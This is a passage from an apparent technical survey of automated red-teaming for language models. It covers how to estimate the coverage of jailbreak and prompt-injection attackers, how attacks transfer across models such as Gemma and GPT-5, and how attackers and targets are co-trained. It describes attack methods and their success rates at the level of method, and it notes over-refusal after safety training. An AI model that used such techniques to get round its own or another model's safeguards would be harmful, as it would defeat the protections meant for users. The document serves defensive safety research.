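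The count may somewhat exaggerate the difference in coverage. A language model assigned the labels. One conversation can have several labels, so an attacker that mixes more strategies in each conversation scores higher. A strategy's presence in a successful conversation also doesn't prove that it caused the success. Because the researchers did not merge similar catalog entries, some strategies may be near-duplicates.

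The most common strategies in successful attacks differed among the three targets, and the ten most common on each target made up only about half of all uses. An attacker that covers one target's weaknesses well may therefore miss many of another's.

### Whether known strategies explain new attacks

*PIPETTE* builds its catalog from the attacker's successes instead of using a fixed one. A small language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the target, leaving out details of the task. An embedding model then turns each description into a vector. A program looks for up to 32 vectors, called basic strategies, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each description's vector. These basic strategies form a dictionary D.

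To test whether the dictionary covers a new attack, the program takes the vector x of the attack's description and finds the weights γ that minimize

½ ‖x − Dγ‖² + λ ‖γ‖₁.

The first term measures how badly the weighted sum fits the description, and the second penalizes large weights, which keeps most of them at zero. A larger language model then reads the attack and the descriptions of the most heavily weighted strategies, and rates how fully these strategies explain the attack. This rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, is the Explainability Score (ES). A reworded version of a known attack should score close to 1, and an attack that uses an entirely new strategy should score close to 0.

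The researchers used this score to track RL-Hammer and PISmith during training. Every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful injections so far and tested how well it explained ChatInject, a published set of injections that neither attacker had trained on. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3 4B as the target and about 0.35 with Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 steps. Both attackers kept finding successful injections, but these did little to help explain the ones in ChatInject.

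The downward drift also shows a flaw in the measure. True coverage cannot fall as successes accumulate, because strategies already found still count. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies may take up most of the dictionary's limited room and crowd out rarer ones.

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an additional reward of

success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with a score of 0.75 earns 0.25, one with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75, and a failed attack earns nothing however new it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the earlier strategies in it, so the attacker cannot profit by returning to an old one. Its dictionaries eventually scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen injections.

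This comparison favors PIPETTE because its attacker trained on the same kind of score. The researchers also did not check the ratings against human judgments, and ChatInject is only one family of attacks.

More independent evidence comes from training targets on each attacker's successful attacks, then attacking them with three other methods. The table gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) among the three, on 40 pairs of user tasks and malicious goals.

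| Target and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3 4B, PISmith had broken 69% of the training pairs at least once and RL-Hammer only 33%, yet the defense trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks was weaker than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defense in all four settings. Some of the differences amount to only one or two pairs, since each pair counts for 2.5 percentage points. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so its lead may not be due to better coverage alone.

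### Estimating what is still missing

The successes found so far contain some information about the strategies still missing. Two standard estimators illustrate this, here with invented numbers.

Suppose a frozen attacker has produced 200 successes, and ten of them are the only example of their strategy. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new strategy is

10 / 200 = 5%.

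If any one of those ten had come last, it would have been new, so about 5% of successes still use a new strategy. That 5% could come from one undiscovered strategy or from fifty rare ones.

The estimate describes only the attacker's successes, so it can be low even when the target has many other weaknesses. For example, if an attacker has collapsed to one strategy and succeeds with it 200 times, no strategy appears exactly once, and the estimate is 0%. That is correct for this attacker, since more samples from it would probably show nothing new. The method also assumes that the successes are independent samples from an attacker that isn't changing, so it doesn't suit attacks collected during training.

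A second attacker provides a partial check. Suppose one attacker finds 20 strategies, another finds 15, and 10 are in common. The first attacker has found two-thirds of the second's strategies. If it has found the same share of all strategies, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 25, so about five have not been found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

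This estimate assumes that the two attackers find strategies independently. Two attackers built from the same language model and trained with the same judge will tend to find the same easy strategies and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the target has 60 exploitable strategies but there are 30 that neither attacker can write, the estimate can still be 30. Attackers that differ in their base model and training method are less likely to miss the same strategies, but neither estimator can detect a strategy that no attacker generates.

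### Thousands of attempts without a success

If an attacker fails in all n independent attempts on a scenario, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3/n, because at that rate it would fail n times in a row only 5% of the time. For 5,120 failed attempts, the limit is about 0.06%.

That limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* took four prohibited behaviors that a lightly trained attacker had failed to elicit from gpt-oss-120b in 5,120 attempts each. It then trained new attackers for each behavior, starting with a version of the target that rarely refused and gradually restoring the original. Against the original target, the new attackers succeeded in 26% to 61% of attempts, depending on the behavior. These rates are more than 400 times the limit for the first attacker. The exact rates are uncertain because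 different judge models agreed on only 78% to 90% of verdicts, but that disagreement is far too small to explain the difference between the attackers.

More training does not necessarily make an attacker's failures more informative. Attackers trained directly against the original target, without the easier versions, never succeeded when tested on three of the four behaviors.

Failures too rare to appear in a test can still occur many times in use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes scale as a major difficulty, since an evaluation may use only thousands of examples. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, 5,000 tests have about a 5% chance of revealing it, but a million responses to users will contain about ten.

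### A lower bound on a behavior

A tester can sometimes measure a rare behavior without waiting for the target to show it. Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, proposed the propensity bound (PRBO) in 2025. It describes PRBO on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

The method samples responses from a second model q that shows the behavior more readily, such as a version of the target with weakened refusals. It then corrects for how unlikely the target p would have been to write them. Let S(x, y) be the judge's score for response y to prompt x, shifted so that a response that fully shows the behavior scores 0 and every other response scores less. Then

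log E_{y ~ p}[ exp(λ S(x, y)) ] ≥ E_{y ~ q}[ λ S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ],

where λ sets how heavily lower scores count. The exponential on the left is 1 for a response that fully shows the behavior and close to 0 for one that scores very low, so the left side is the logarithm of the behavior's rate with some partial credit. The right side can never exceed it, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

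Suppose the target shows a behavior in one of every 10,000 responses to some prompt, and q shows it every time, with each possible wording making up the same share of these responses as it does for the target. Every response sampled from q is then 10,000 times less likely under the target than under q, and the bound equals the true rate. With direct sampling, a tester would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

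The bound is lower if q favors different wordings than the target does in its harmful responses. Suppose those responses take two forms equally often, but q writes one form 90% of the time and the other 10%. The bound is then about 0.7 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If q never writes the second form, the bound falls to 0.5 in 10,000. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a similar problem with a method that mixes the target with a second model. If the second model favors one insult, mixing it in makes only that insult more common, and the estimate for insults as a whole comes out far too low.

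A trained attacker can use the right side of the inequality as its reward and search for prompts that raise it. This gives the attacker feedback long before the target first misbehaves. The method requires access to the probabilities the target assigns to responses, and its results depend on the quality of the judge's scores. It also needs many samples, because the inequality holds for the average and a single sample can be well above or below that average.

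When the bound is high, the target will exhibit the behavior at least that often on that prompt. The behavior may still be present, or even common, when the bound is low, because the attacker may have missed a better prompt or q may match the target poorly.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* contains examples of such misses. The researchers first trained a separate attacker for each behavior and compared the two methods on 12 combinations of behavior and target. Attackers trained with the propensity bound succeeded on only one combination. Those trained on gradually harder targets succeeded on all 12, though for some combinations they succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The ranking reversed when one attacker was trained on eight behaviors at once. On 39 held-out behaviors, the propensity-bound attackers succeeded in 60% of single attempts against Gemma 4 31B, compared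 with 44% for attackers trained on gradually harder targets. A tester who had used only one of the methods could have wrongly concluded that some behaviors could not be elicited.

A tester can put an upper bound on the risk of harmful responses by fixing in advance how the prompts are chosen. NWQuantum's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* reports both lower and upper bounds on this risk under specified distributions of prompts. For DeepSeek-R1, one lower bound in cybercrime scenarios exceeds 70%. An upper bound applies only to the distribution it was calculated for, and an attacker can write prompts that are very unlikely under that distribution or excluded from it.

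### Failures nobody defined in advance

All these methods need a judge, so someone must already have decided what counts as a failure. Casper and colleagues argue that starting from that point leaves out much of the problem, and they compare realistic red-teaming to "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". They reason that if a classifier can already recognize a failure reliably, the developer can use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, and red-teaming adds little.

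Their procedure therefore starts by sampling the target's ordinary output. With GPT-2-xl, they collected 80,000 sentences, grouped them by the target's internal activations, and drew equally from each group so that common kinds of output did not dominate the sample. People then examine the sample, choose categories and label it before the attacker's training begins. In the test on GPT-3's false statements, the researchers added the label "neither" as a result of this examination, and it applied to 18% of the 20,000 statements.

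Even then, people often disagreed about what counted as a failure. Two people labeled each statement, and they chose the same label only 60.5% of the time. For 11.7% of the statements, one chose "true" and the other "false".

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader search on six open-weight models. It started from general concerns, such as harm to users, misinformation and false accounts of the model's own actions, and used automated searches to find prompts that triggered such behavior. Grouping similar prompts produced over 1,300 patterns, including some that few testers would have thought to look for. For instance, one model responded in Russian to an English question about ethics. The study then sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behavior occurred, which ranged from 1% of responses to nearly all of them.

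The searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, an early version of the self-harm instructions led the judge to count a harmless suggestion as dangerous advice. People reviewed the results, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

Both approaches can still miss failures. *WeirdChat* searched only responses to a single message, so it could not find behavior that develops over a long conversation. Casper and colleagues drew their categories from the target's output when it was not under attack, which may not include failures that only an attack brings out. A tester could find some of these failures by sampling again from the target's responses to the trained attacker, including those the judge did not flag.

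## Reusing a trained attacker after the target changes

When a developer updates the target, a tester can keep using the old attacker without retraining it. The attacker still writes the same kinds of attacks, but they may succeed more or less often.

How different the new target is from the old one depends on what changed. The tester may have moved to another model that is about as robust. The developer may have released a more capable successor or given the existing model new safety training. The developer may also have trained the target on this attacker's own attacks, since fixing the target is usually the purpose of red-teaming. A single release often combines several of these changes.

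### How many more samples an update requires

Suppose that in one scenario each attack had a 2% chance of working on the old target (α = 0.02) and has a 0.2% chance on the new one (α = 0.002). The chance that at least one of N attacks works is 1 − (1 − α)^N, so a tester needed 149 attacks for a 95% chance of at least one success before the update and needs about 1,500 after it. A tester who still samples only 149 has a 26% chance of finding an attack that works.

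Extra sampling can make up for some of the attacker's lost effectiveness, but when the loss is large enough, it is better to retrain. Over 500 scenarios, the extra samples come to about 675,000 queries, more than 13 times the 50,000 that training took in the earlier break-even example.

A strong attacker can lose just as much effectiveness without the tester noticing. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.05, at least one of 100 samples still succeeds more than 99% of the time, so the attack success rate (ASR) over 100 samples barely changes. The tester can detect the tenfold drop by measuring the success rate of single attempts.

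### Why the same attacks might work on many models

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* gives a reason to expect α to survive a change of target. Most language models learn how likely each response is, given a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and responses together, so it can also sample prompts that could plausibly precede a given harmful response. Since most models are trained on much the same internet text, they should learn largely similar associations between prompts and responses. Prompts sampled this way should therefore work on many targets, even though the attacker never queried any of them.

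The paper turns this into a proof with two assumptions. Let q be a reference distribution over prompts and responses, which one can think of as the text all the models learned from. Let y* be the harmful response, p the attacker and P_t the target. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The assumptions are

TV( q(x | y*), p(x | y*) ) ≤ ε₁

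TV( q(y | x), P_t(y | x) ) ≤ ε₂ for every prompt x.

The first requires the attacker to write roughly the prompts that the reference would pair with the harmful response. The second requires the target to answer prompts roughly as the reference would.

Now let α be the chance that a sampled prompt gets an average judge score of at least τ on the target, where scores run from 0 to 1. By the second assumption, a prompt's average score on the target differs from its score under the reference by at most ε₂. Any prompt that scores at least τ + ε₂ under the reference therefore scores at least τ on the target. By the first assumption, the attacker's chance of writing such a prompt is at most ε₁ below the reference's. Together these give

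α ≥ q( S | y* ) − ε₁,

where S is the set of prompts that score at least τ + ε₂ under the reference.

For example, suppose τ = 0.5, ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.2. If 12% of the prompts that the reference pairs with the harmful response score at least 0.7, then α is at least 7%, and 42 samples are enough for a 95% chance of success. This guarantee holds for every target within 0.2 of the reference.

The second assumption is harder to meet after safety training. A well-trained target may almost always refuse where the reference would almost always comply, which puts ε₂ close to 1. In the example, once ε₂ exceeds 0.5, a prompt would need a score above 1 to belong to S, so the bound provides no guarantee.

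The paper answers that the reference doesn't have to be internet text. The proof needs the assumptions only for high-scoring prompts, and even the safety-trained target can be the reference, which makes ε₂ zero. Using the target this way keeps the formula valid but removes the reason to expect transfer, because each target would then have its own reference, and the attacker might be close to some references and far from others. How much of α remains after safety training is therefore an empirical question.

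### The diffusion attacker on seven targets

The researchers sampled 2,000 attacks for each of 100 JailbreakBench behaviors and used the same method on six open models. Three of these are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers trained to resist attacks. The table compares the attacker's ASR with the ASRs of random changes to the request and GCG strings optimized on the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

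| Target | Diffusion attacker | Random changes | GCG strings from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Latent adversarial training | 98% | 6% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 77% | 7% |
| MixAT | 88% | 2% | 0% |

The results on the first three targets are weak evidence for the diffusion attacker, since random changes did equally well. On the defended versions, the diffusion attacker did far better. Against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it also succeeded on 53% of behaviors using 100 attacks per behavior, compared with 13% for random changes and 4% for GCG strings.

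The success rates are high partly because a judge's false positives add up over 2,000 attempts. With a different judge, the attacker's ASR fell from 98% to 82% on the target with latent adversarial training and from 88% to 45% on MixAT. In the IHO study, a similar untrained diffusion attacker with 512 attempts and a stricter threshold succeeded on only 25% of held-out behaviors against the circuit-breaker target. But false positives cannot explain the attacker's whole lead over random changes, which had just as many attempts under the same judge.

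Sampling backward from the response also did better than only rewording the request. Using 2,000 paraphrases from a version of Llama 3 without refusals gave ASRs of 59%, 41% and 20% on the three defended targets.

The first assumption also has some support. More training data should bring an attacker closer to the reference, and a diffusion model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens had attack success rates of 96%, 98% and 80% on the defended targets, compared with 3%, 39% and 5% for one trained on 580 billion tokens. However, the weaker model had also started out as an ordinary left-to-right model, which may have made it worse at working backward.

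### Training the target on the attacker's own samples

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) used the diffusion attacker to build a defense. For each harmful behavior in their training set, the researchers sampled 1,000 attacks, kept the 16 most effective, and trained the target to refuse them. In the full method, they also searched at each training step for the most damaging change to the target's internal representation of the attack. The table shows the ASR on 100 behaviors from a different benchmark. The last column counts a behavior as broken if any of five attack methods succeeded.

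| Version of Llama 3 8B | Diffusion attacker | GCG | Random changes | Any of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 9% | 0% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 92% | 3% | 56% | 94% |
| MixAT | 77% | 4% | 2% | 77% |
| Diffusion attacks only | 23% | 20% | 88% | 88% |
| Full method | 32% | 8% | 0% | 36% |

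The diffusion attacker still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 77% to 94% after safety training that did not use its samples. Training on those samples cut its ASR to 23%. On a second target, Qwen 2.5 14B, the full method lowered the attacker's ASR from 99% to 14%.

Training the target only on diffusion attacks cut the diffusion attacker's ASR by three-quarters, to 23%, but random changes still broke 88% of behaviors. A tester with only the diffusion attacker would have greatly overestimated the target's robustness, because the share of behaviors that some method could break fell only from 100% to 88%.

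Some of the improvement may also come from the model refusing too much. In a test of over-refusal, the original model answered 66% of requests and the fully trained one answered 46%.

GPT-Red shows a similar decline. According to OpenAI, only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

### Jailbreak-Zero: one large pool of attacks

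*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker in an untrained and a trained form. In the untrained form, Gemma 3 27B receives a description of a harmful behavior and writes 1,000 attacks without revising any of them. Two small open models stand in for the real target. Each responds to every attack five times, a judge scores the responses, and the 30 best attacks go to the real target.

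On 200 HarmBench behaviors, this approach had an attack success rate of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human reviewers rejected 18% of the responses that the judge flagged as harmful, but they confirmed at least one harmful response for each of the 199 behaviors they checked. The count of 30 attempts excludes most of the computation, because the stand-in models generate 10,000 responses per behavior.

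The researchers then compared the single pass with PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which refine their attacks step by step. All three methods used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker. The researchers first allowed each method the same number of queries to the attacker, then the same number of tokens, counting each output token as three input tokens.

| Method | GPT-4o, equal queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal queries | GPT-4o, equal tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal tokens |
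|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 22.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 37.5% | 86.5% | 37.0% |

The query comparison counts only calls to the attacker, not the stand-ins' responses. The advantage also depends on a capable attacker. With Vicuna 13B in place of Gemma, the full single-pass method succeeded on only 30.5% of behaviors against Claude, while replacing its instructions with PAIR's made almost no difference.

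A large pool of attacks suits reuse because the attacker writes it without seeing any target's responses. After the target changes, the tester can score the same pool again and pick different attacks.

**Unseen policies.** A developer may change its rules along with its model. To test this case, the researchers replaced specific behaviors with the 14 harm categories in Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier flagged all five of the target's responses, and a category as covered if more than 10% of attacks succeeded. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained attacker covered nine categories.

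The attacker was fine-tuned with DPO on nine of the 14 categories and tested on the other five. Training raised success rates by a factor of two to four in both groups. With 2,000 training pairs per category, the attacker covered 13 of the 14 categories, including at least four of the five it had not trained on, and its average success rate per attack rose from 21.1% to 56.2%. With more than 3,000 pairs per category, results on the unseen categories got worse, which is another case of overfitting to the trained goals.

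The five unseen categories were the ones where the untrained attacker had done worst, which made the test harder. But the target and the judge were the same in training and testing. People checked 140 successful attacks and found that 118 (84%) had produced a harmful response.

**A target fine-tuned to refuse earlier attacks.** The researchers also simulated two rounds of repair, each time collecting successful attacks, fine-tuning the target to refuse them, and attacking it again. They retrained the fine-tuned attacker against each new version of the target and left the untrained attacker unchanged. The table gives the success rate per attack and the average number of distinct topics among the successes in a category.

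| Rounds of repair | Untrained, success | Untrained, topics | Retrained, success | Retrained, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 196 | 48.4% | 321 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 182 | 42.1% | 302 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 165 | 39.4% | 306 |

The untrained attacker lost about a third of its success rate and the retrained one about a fifth. Retraining seems to offset part of the repair's effect. The test does not include a trained attacker that was left unchanged, so it cannot show how much of the 39.4% comes from retraining and how much the original attacker would have kept anyway.

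Attacks that worked on Llama 3 8B also worked 81% to 87% of the time on four Mistral and Qwen models, while attacks found on three of those models worked only 61% to 63% of the time on Llama. (The table's labels leave the direction of transfer unclear, but only this reading fits each model's own success rate.) Llama was the hardest of these models to attack, so attacks seem to transfer more easily from a robust model to a weaker one than the other way around. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* only partly supports this. IHO attackers trained on weak targets failed against robust ones, but those trained on robust targets also lost effectiveness against weak ones.

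The untrained attacker did worse on newer models. Its ASR was 70.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-5 it was 23.0% with minimal reasoning and 14.0% with low reasoning, compared with 99.5% on GPT-4o. The results exclude medium reasoning because OpenAI's service rejected most of the attacks at that setting before GPT-5 responded.

### Old attacks on four generations of Gemma

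Successive versions of one model family provide a more direct test. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) covers four generations of Google's Gemma, from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024 to a 31-billion-parameter model released in 2026. Mitra used quality-diversity search, the method behind Rainbow Teaming, to build three archives of attacks against each generation, then replayed every archive unchanged on the other three.

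Of the archived attacks built for each Gemma generation, an average of 21.3% drew harmful responses from Gemma 1, 19.0% from Gemma 2, 33.7% from Gemma 3 and 12.3% from Gemma 4. Against generations they were not built for, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks did so. Old archives worked least well against Gemma 4, where 1.4% to 2.8% of the attacks drew harmful responses.

Even these low figures may overstate the value of the old attacks. HarmBench requests with no attack added drew harmful responses 11.3% of the time from Gemma 3 and 4.6% of the time from Gemma 4, both higher than the rates for the transferred archives. The comparison is rough because the archives spread their attacks across harm categories and disguises, some of which may confuse the target, while the plain requests follow HarmBench's own mix.

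The paper's first version reported far more transfer because it counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, 44% to 46% of the old attacks succeeded on Gemma 3, but the judge rated most of those responses harmless. According to the corrected version, the old measure overstates harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

The study has several weaknesses. It has only three archives per generation, too few to show a statistically significant difference between any two models. A larger judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses that the original judge had labeled harmful. The targets also ran with their randomness switched off, so the search could select attacks that depended on tiny details of one model's behavior and would be unlikely to transfer.

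Transfer is also harder for an archive than for a trained attacker, because the archive's texts are fixed. A frozen attacker can still generate new samples, and a tester can draw more of them when α falls. The Gemma results therefore show how quickly stored attacks go out of date, but a trained attacker may stay useful for longer.

A successor is not always safer, since Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 in every run. Vulnerability also changed unevenly across categories. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 2% in cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% in misinformation. An attacker that had specialized in misinformation would therefore have had a better chance of remaining useful than one that had specialized in cybercrime, which would have become nearly useless.

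### When the target becomes more capable than the attacker

A frozen attacker's general ability also stays the same while targets improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied the capability gap between attacker and target in more than 600 pairs. They used four jailbreak methods in which a language model writes the attacks, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 behaviors. For each pair, they took the attack success rate (ASR) of the best method. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

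If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

For each target, they fitted a straight line between this gap and the logit of the ASR:

logit(ASR) = k · δ + b.

The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For an attacker that scores about 62%, as the strongest in the study did, the line predicts that ASR falls from 68% against a target that scores 40% to 31% against an equally capable target, 9% against one that scores 80%, and 2% against one that scores 90%. If the relationship holds over time, a fixed attacker's ASR will fall as its targets improve.

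The study compares different models instead of successive versions of one model, so it can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, which may have improved at the same time. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama's developers had given these models unusually heavy safety training.

The other difficulty is that the attackers were prompted, not trained to find attacks that work. The researchers had fine-tuned them only to stop refusing. Training can make a model better at attacking than its general ability would suggest. Li and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter investigator, for instance, elicited every harmful sentence in their test from an 8-billion-parameter target. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss such a jump in attacking ability, though they add that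 attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones.

A trained attacker can thus become outdated in two ways. The weaknesses it learned to exploit may disappear, and the target may get better at recognizing what any attack is trying to do. Retraining helps with the first problem, but the second may require a more capable base model. The capability study provides evidence only about the second problem.

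### Regression tests and robustness tests

In regression testing, software developers rerun old tests after every change to check that faults they fixed have not come back. A frozen attacker suits this well because using the same attacker each time makes results comparable between versions. A robustness test, by contrast, measures how well the target withstands an attacker that has adapted to it.

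If a frozen attacker still succeeds, the target is still vulnerable, and an adapted attacker should do at least as well with the same number of attempts. If the frozen attacker fails, the target may be safer or the attacker may be outdated.

A regression test can mislead a tester who reads it as a robustness test, as the Gemma study shows. Archives built against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A new search against Gemma 3 produced archives that succeeded 33.7% of the time, so Gemma 3 was more vulnerable to new attacks despite its resistance to the old ones.

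A tester can distinguish the two explanations by adapting the attacker on a sample of scenarios. Suppose the frozen attacker's ASR on the office assistant falls from 60% to 10% over 500 scenarios. The tester retrains the attacker against the new version, or runs separate searches, and retries 50 of the scenarios with the same number of attempts as before. If the ASR on those 50 is 55%, the old attacker was outdated and the assistant is probably about as vulnerable as before. The margin of error with 50 scenarios is about 14 percentage points, small enough to tell 55% from 10%.

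If the ASR stays near 10%, the tester should check that the assistant still completes its ordinary tasks, since a target that refuses everything will also defeat every attack. A different kind of attacker is then worth trying. The Llama model trained only on diffusion attacks would have passed a test with more samples from the diffusion attacker, but random changes to the wording still made it fail on 88 of 100 behaviors.

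## Training the attacker and the target together

A frozen attacker goes out of date as the target changes. Co-training updates both, in turn or at the same time, each against the current version of the other. Depending on the project, the useful product may be a more robust target, a stronger attacker, or the collection of attacks found during training.

### The two rewards and the order of updates

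Let φ be the target's parameters and r_φ(x, s) the probability that attack x succeeds in scenario s against that version of the target. The attacker's objective is the same as before, except that φ now changes during training:

maximize over θ: E_s [ E_{x ~ π_θ(x | s)} [ r_φ(x, s) ] ].

The target has the opposite aim, plus a second one:

maximize over φ: E_s [ E_{x ~ π_θ(x | s)} [ 1 − r_φ(x, s) ] ] + E_u [ h_φ(u) ],

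where u is an ordinary request and h_φ(u) scores how helpful the response is. Without the second term, the target could win by refusing everything.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses rewards of this form and alternates between training the two models every ten steps. The attacker trains alone first, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Without this initial training, the average success rate of HarmBench attacks on the finished target rose from 4.9% to 7.1%. The rate for WildJailbreak, another collection of attacks, rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though the results varied widely between runs.

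A stronger attacker also produced a more robust target. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice the size cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the target from 31.7% to 21.2%. However, the target answered 88.8% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 95.6%.

### MART's rounds of attack and repair

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) alternated between attacking the target model and repairing it, using only supervised fine-tuning. The attacker and target both started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the attacker first learned from about 1,700 human-written prompts.

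In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The target responds, and two scoring models rate each response for safety and helpfulness. If the response is unsafe, the old prompt and the new one become a training pair that teaches the attacker to turn one successful attack into another. If the response scores well on both, it becomes a training example for the target. In one case, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the target did not train on it.

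After four rounds, the rate of unsafe responses was up to 84.7% lower than in a model with little safety training. Helpfulness on ordinary requests stayed about the same.

The target is trained only on its own good responses, so it learns nothing from an attack that succeeds every time. To get more examples, Ge and colleagues put a safety instruction before the prompts in the first round and sampled several responses to each prompt in the last round. The attacker learns only to write variations on past successes, which similarly limits it to the topics and styles of the original prompts.

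### One model in both roles

MART keeps each model fixed while it collects a whole round of data. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single model to play both roles and updates it after each batch of fresh attacks. The model rewrites a seed prompt as the attacker, then responds to the rewritten prompt as the target. Half of the seed prompts are harmful and half are harmless. In both roles the model reasons privately before writing, and the other role receives only the final text.

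A judge decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the target refused. The target receives two rewards, each of adjustable size. The first is positive for a harmless response and negative for a harmful one. The second is positive if the target refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The attacker receives the same two rewards with the signs reversed, so it can also gain by making a harmless request look dangerous enough that the target refuses it. A separate reward encourages the attacker to keep the intent of the seed prompt.

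Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of this game, in which a reward below zero means an unsafe response and a plain refusal earns exactly zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. The target can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to a response with a reward below zero, the attacker could gain by always sending that prompt, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. So the judge must rate every response at equilibrium as safe. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it doesn't rule out harmful responses that the judge misses.

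Self-play made the targets safer but far from perfectly safe. For Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate of harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks. Human-written jailbreaks from the DAN collection succeeded about 10% of the time against both the self-play and fixed-set versions. An attack method that plans whole conversations still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play training took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

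The judge stays fixed in this design, so both roles can learn to exploit its mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as a third role, using labels decided by majority vote among several expert judges.

### Resetting the attacker after each repair

*Active Attacks* fine-tunes the target during training, mainly to make the attacker search more widely. The attacker is trained as a GFlowNet, which samples attacks in proportion to their reward. At regular intervals, the method fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks found so far. It then resets the attacker to its original state and clears the memory of attacks it was training on. Because the old attacks now earn little reward, the reset attacker has to find others. A separate store keeps the successful attacks from every round, and a final attacker trains on all of them.

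The study compared this method with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, using the same number of reward queries. The ordinary method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time on a target trained to refuse the new method's attacks. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on a target trained to refuse the ordinary method's attacks. These rates come from different attackers on different targets, although the paper presents them as an improvement by a factor of over 400. The 31% figure is more informative because it shows that the new method found many attacks that the ordinary one had missed.

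The repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or roughly 6%, to about 22.5 hours of training. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. The method requires a target that the tester can fine-tune, which rules out most commercial models. A tester could use an open model as a substitute, but the attacks would then have to transfer to the commercial model.

### GPT-Red and its population of targets

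OpenAI used a smaller version of this approach before GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find and repair weaknesses in its browser agent.

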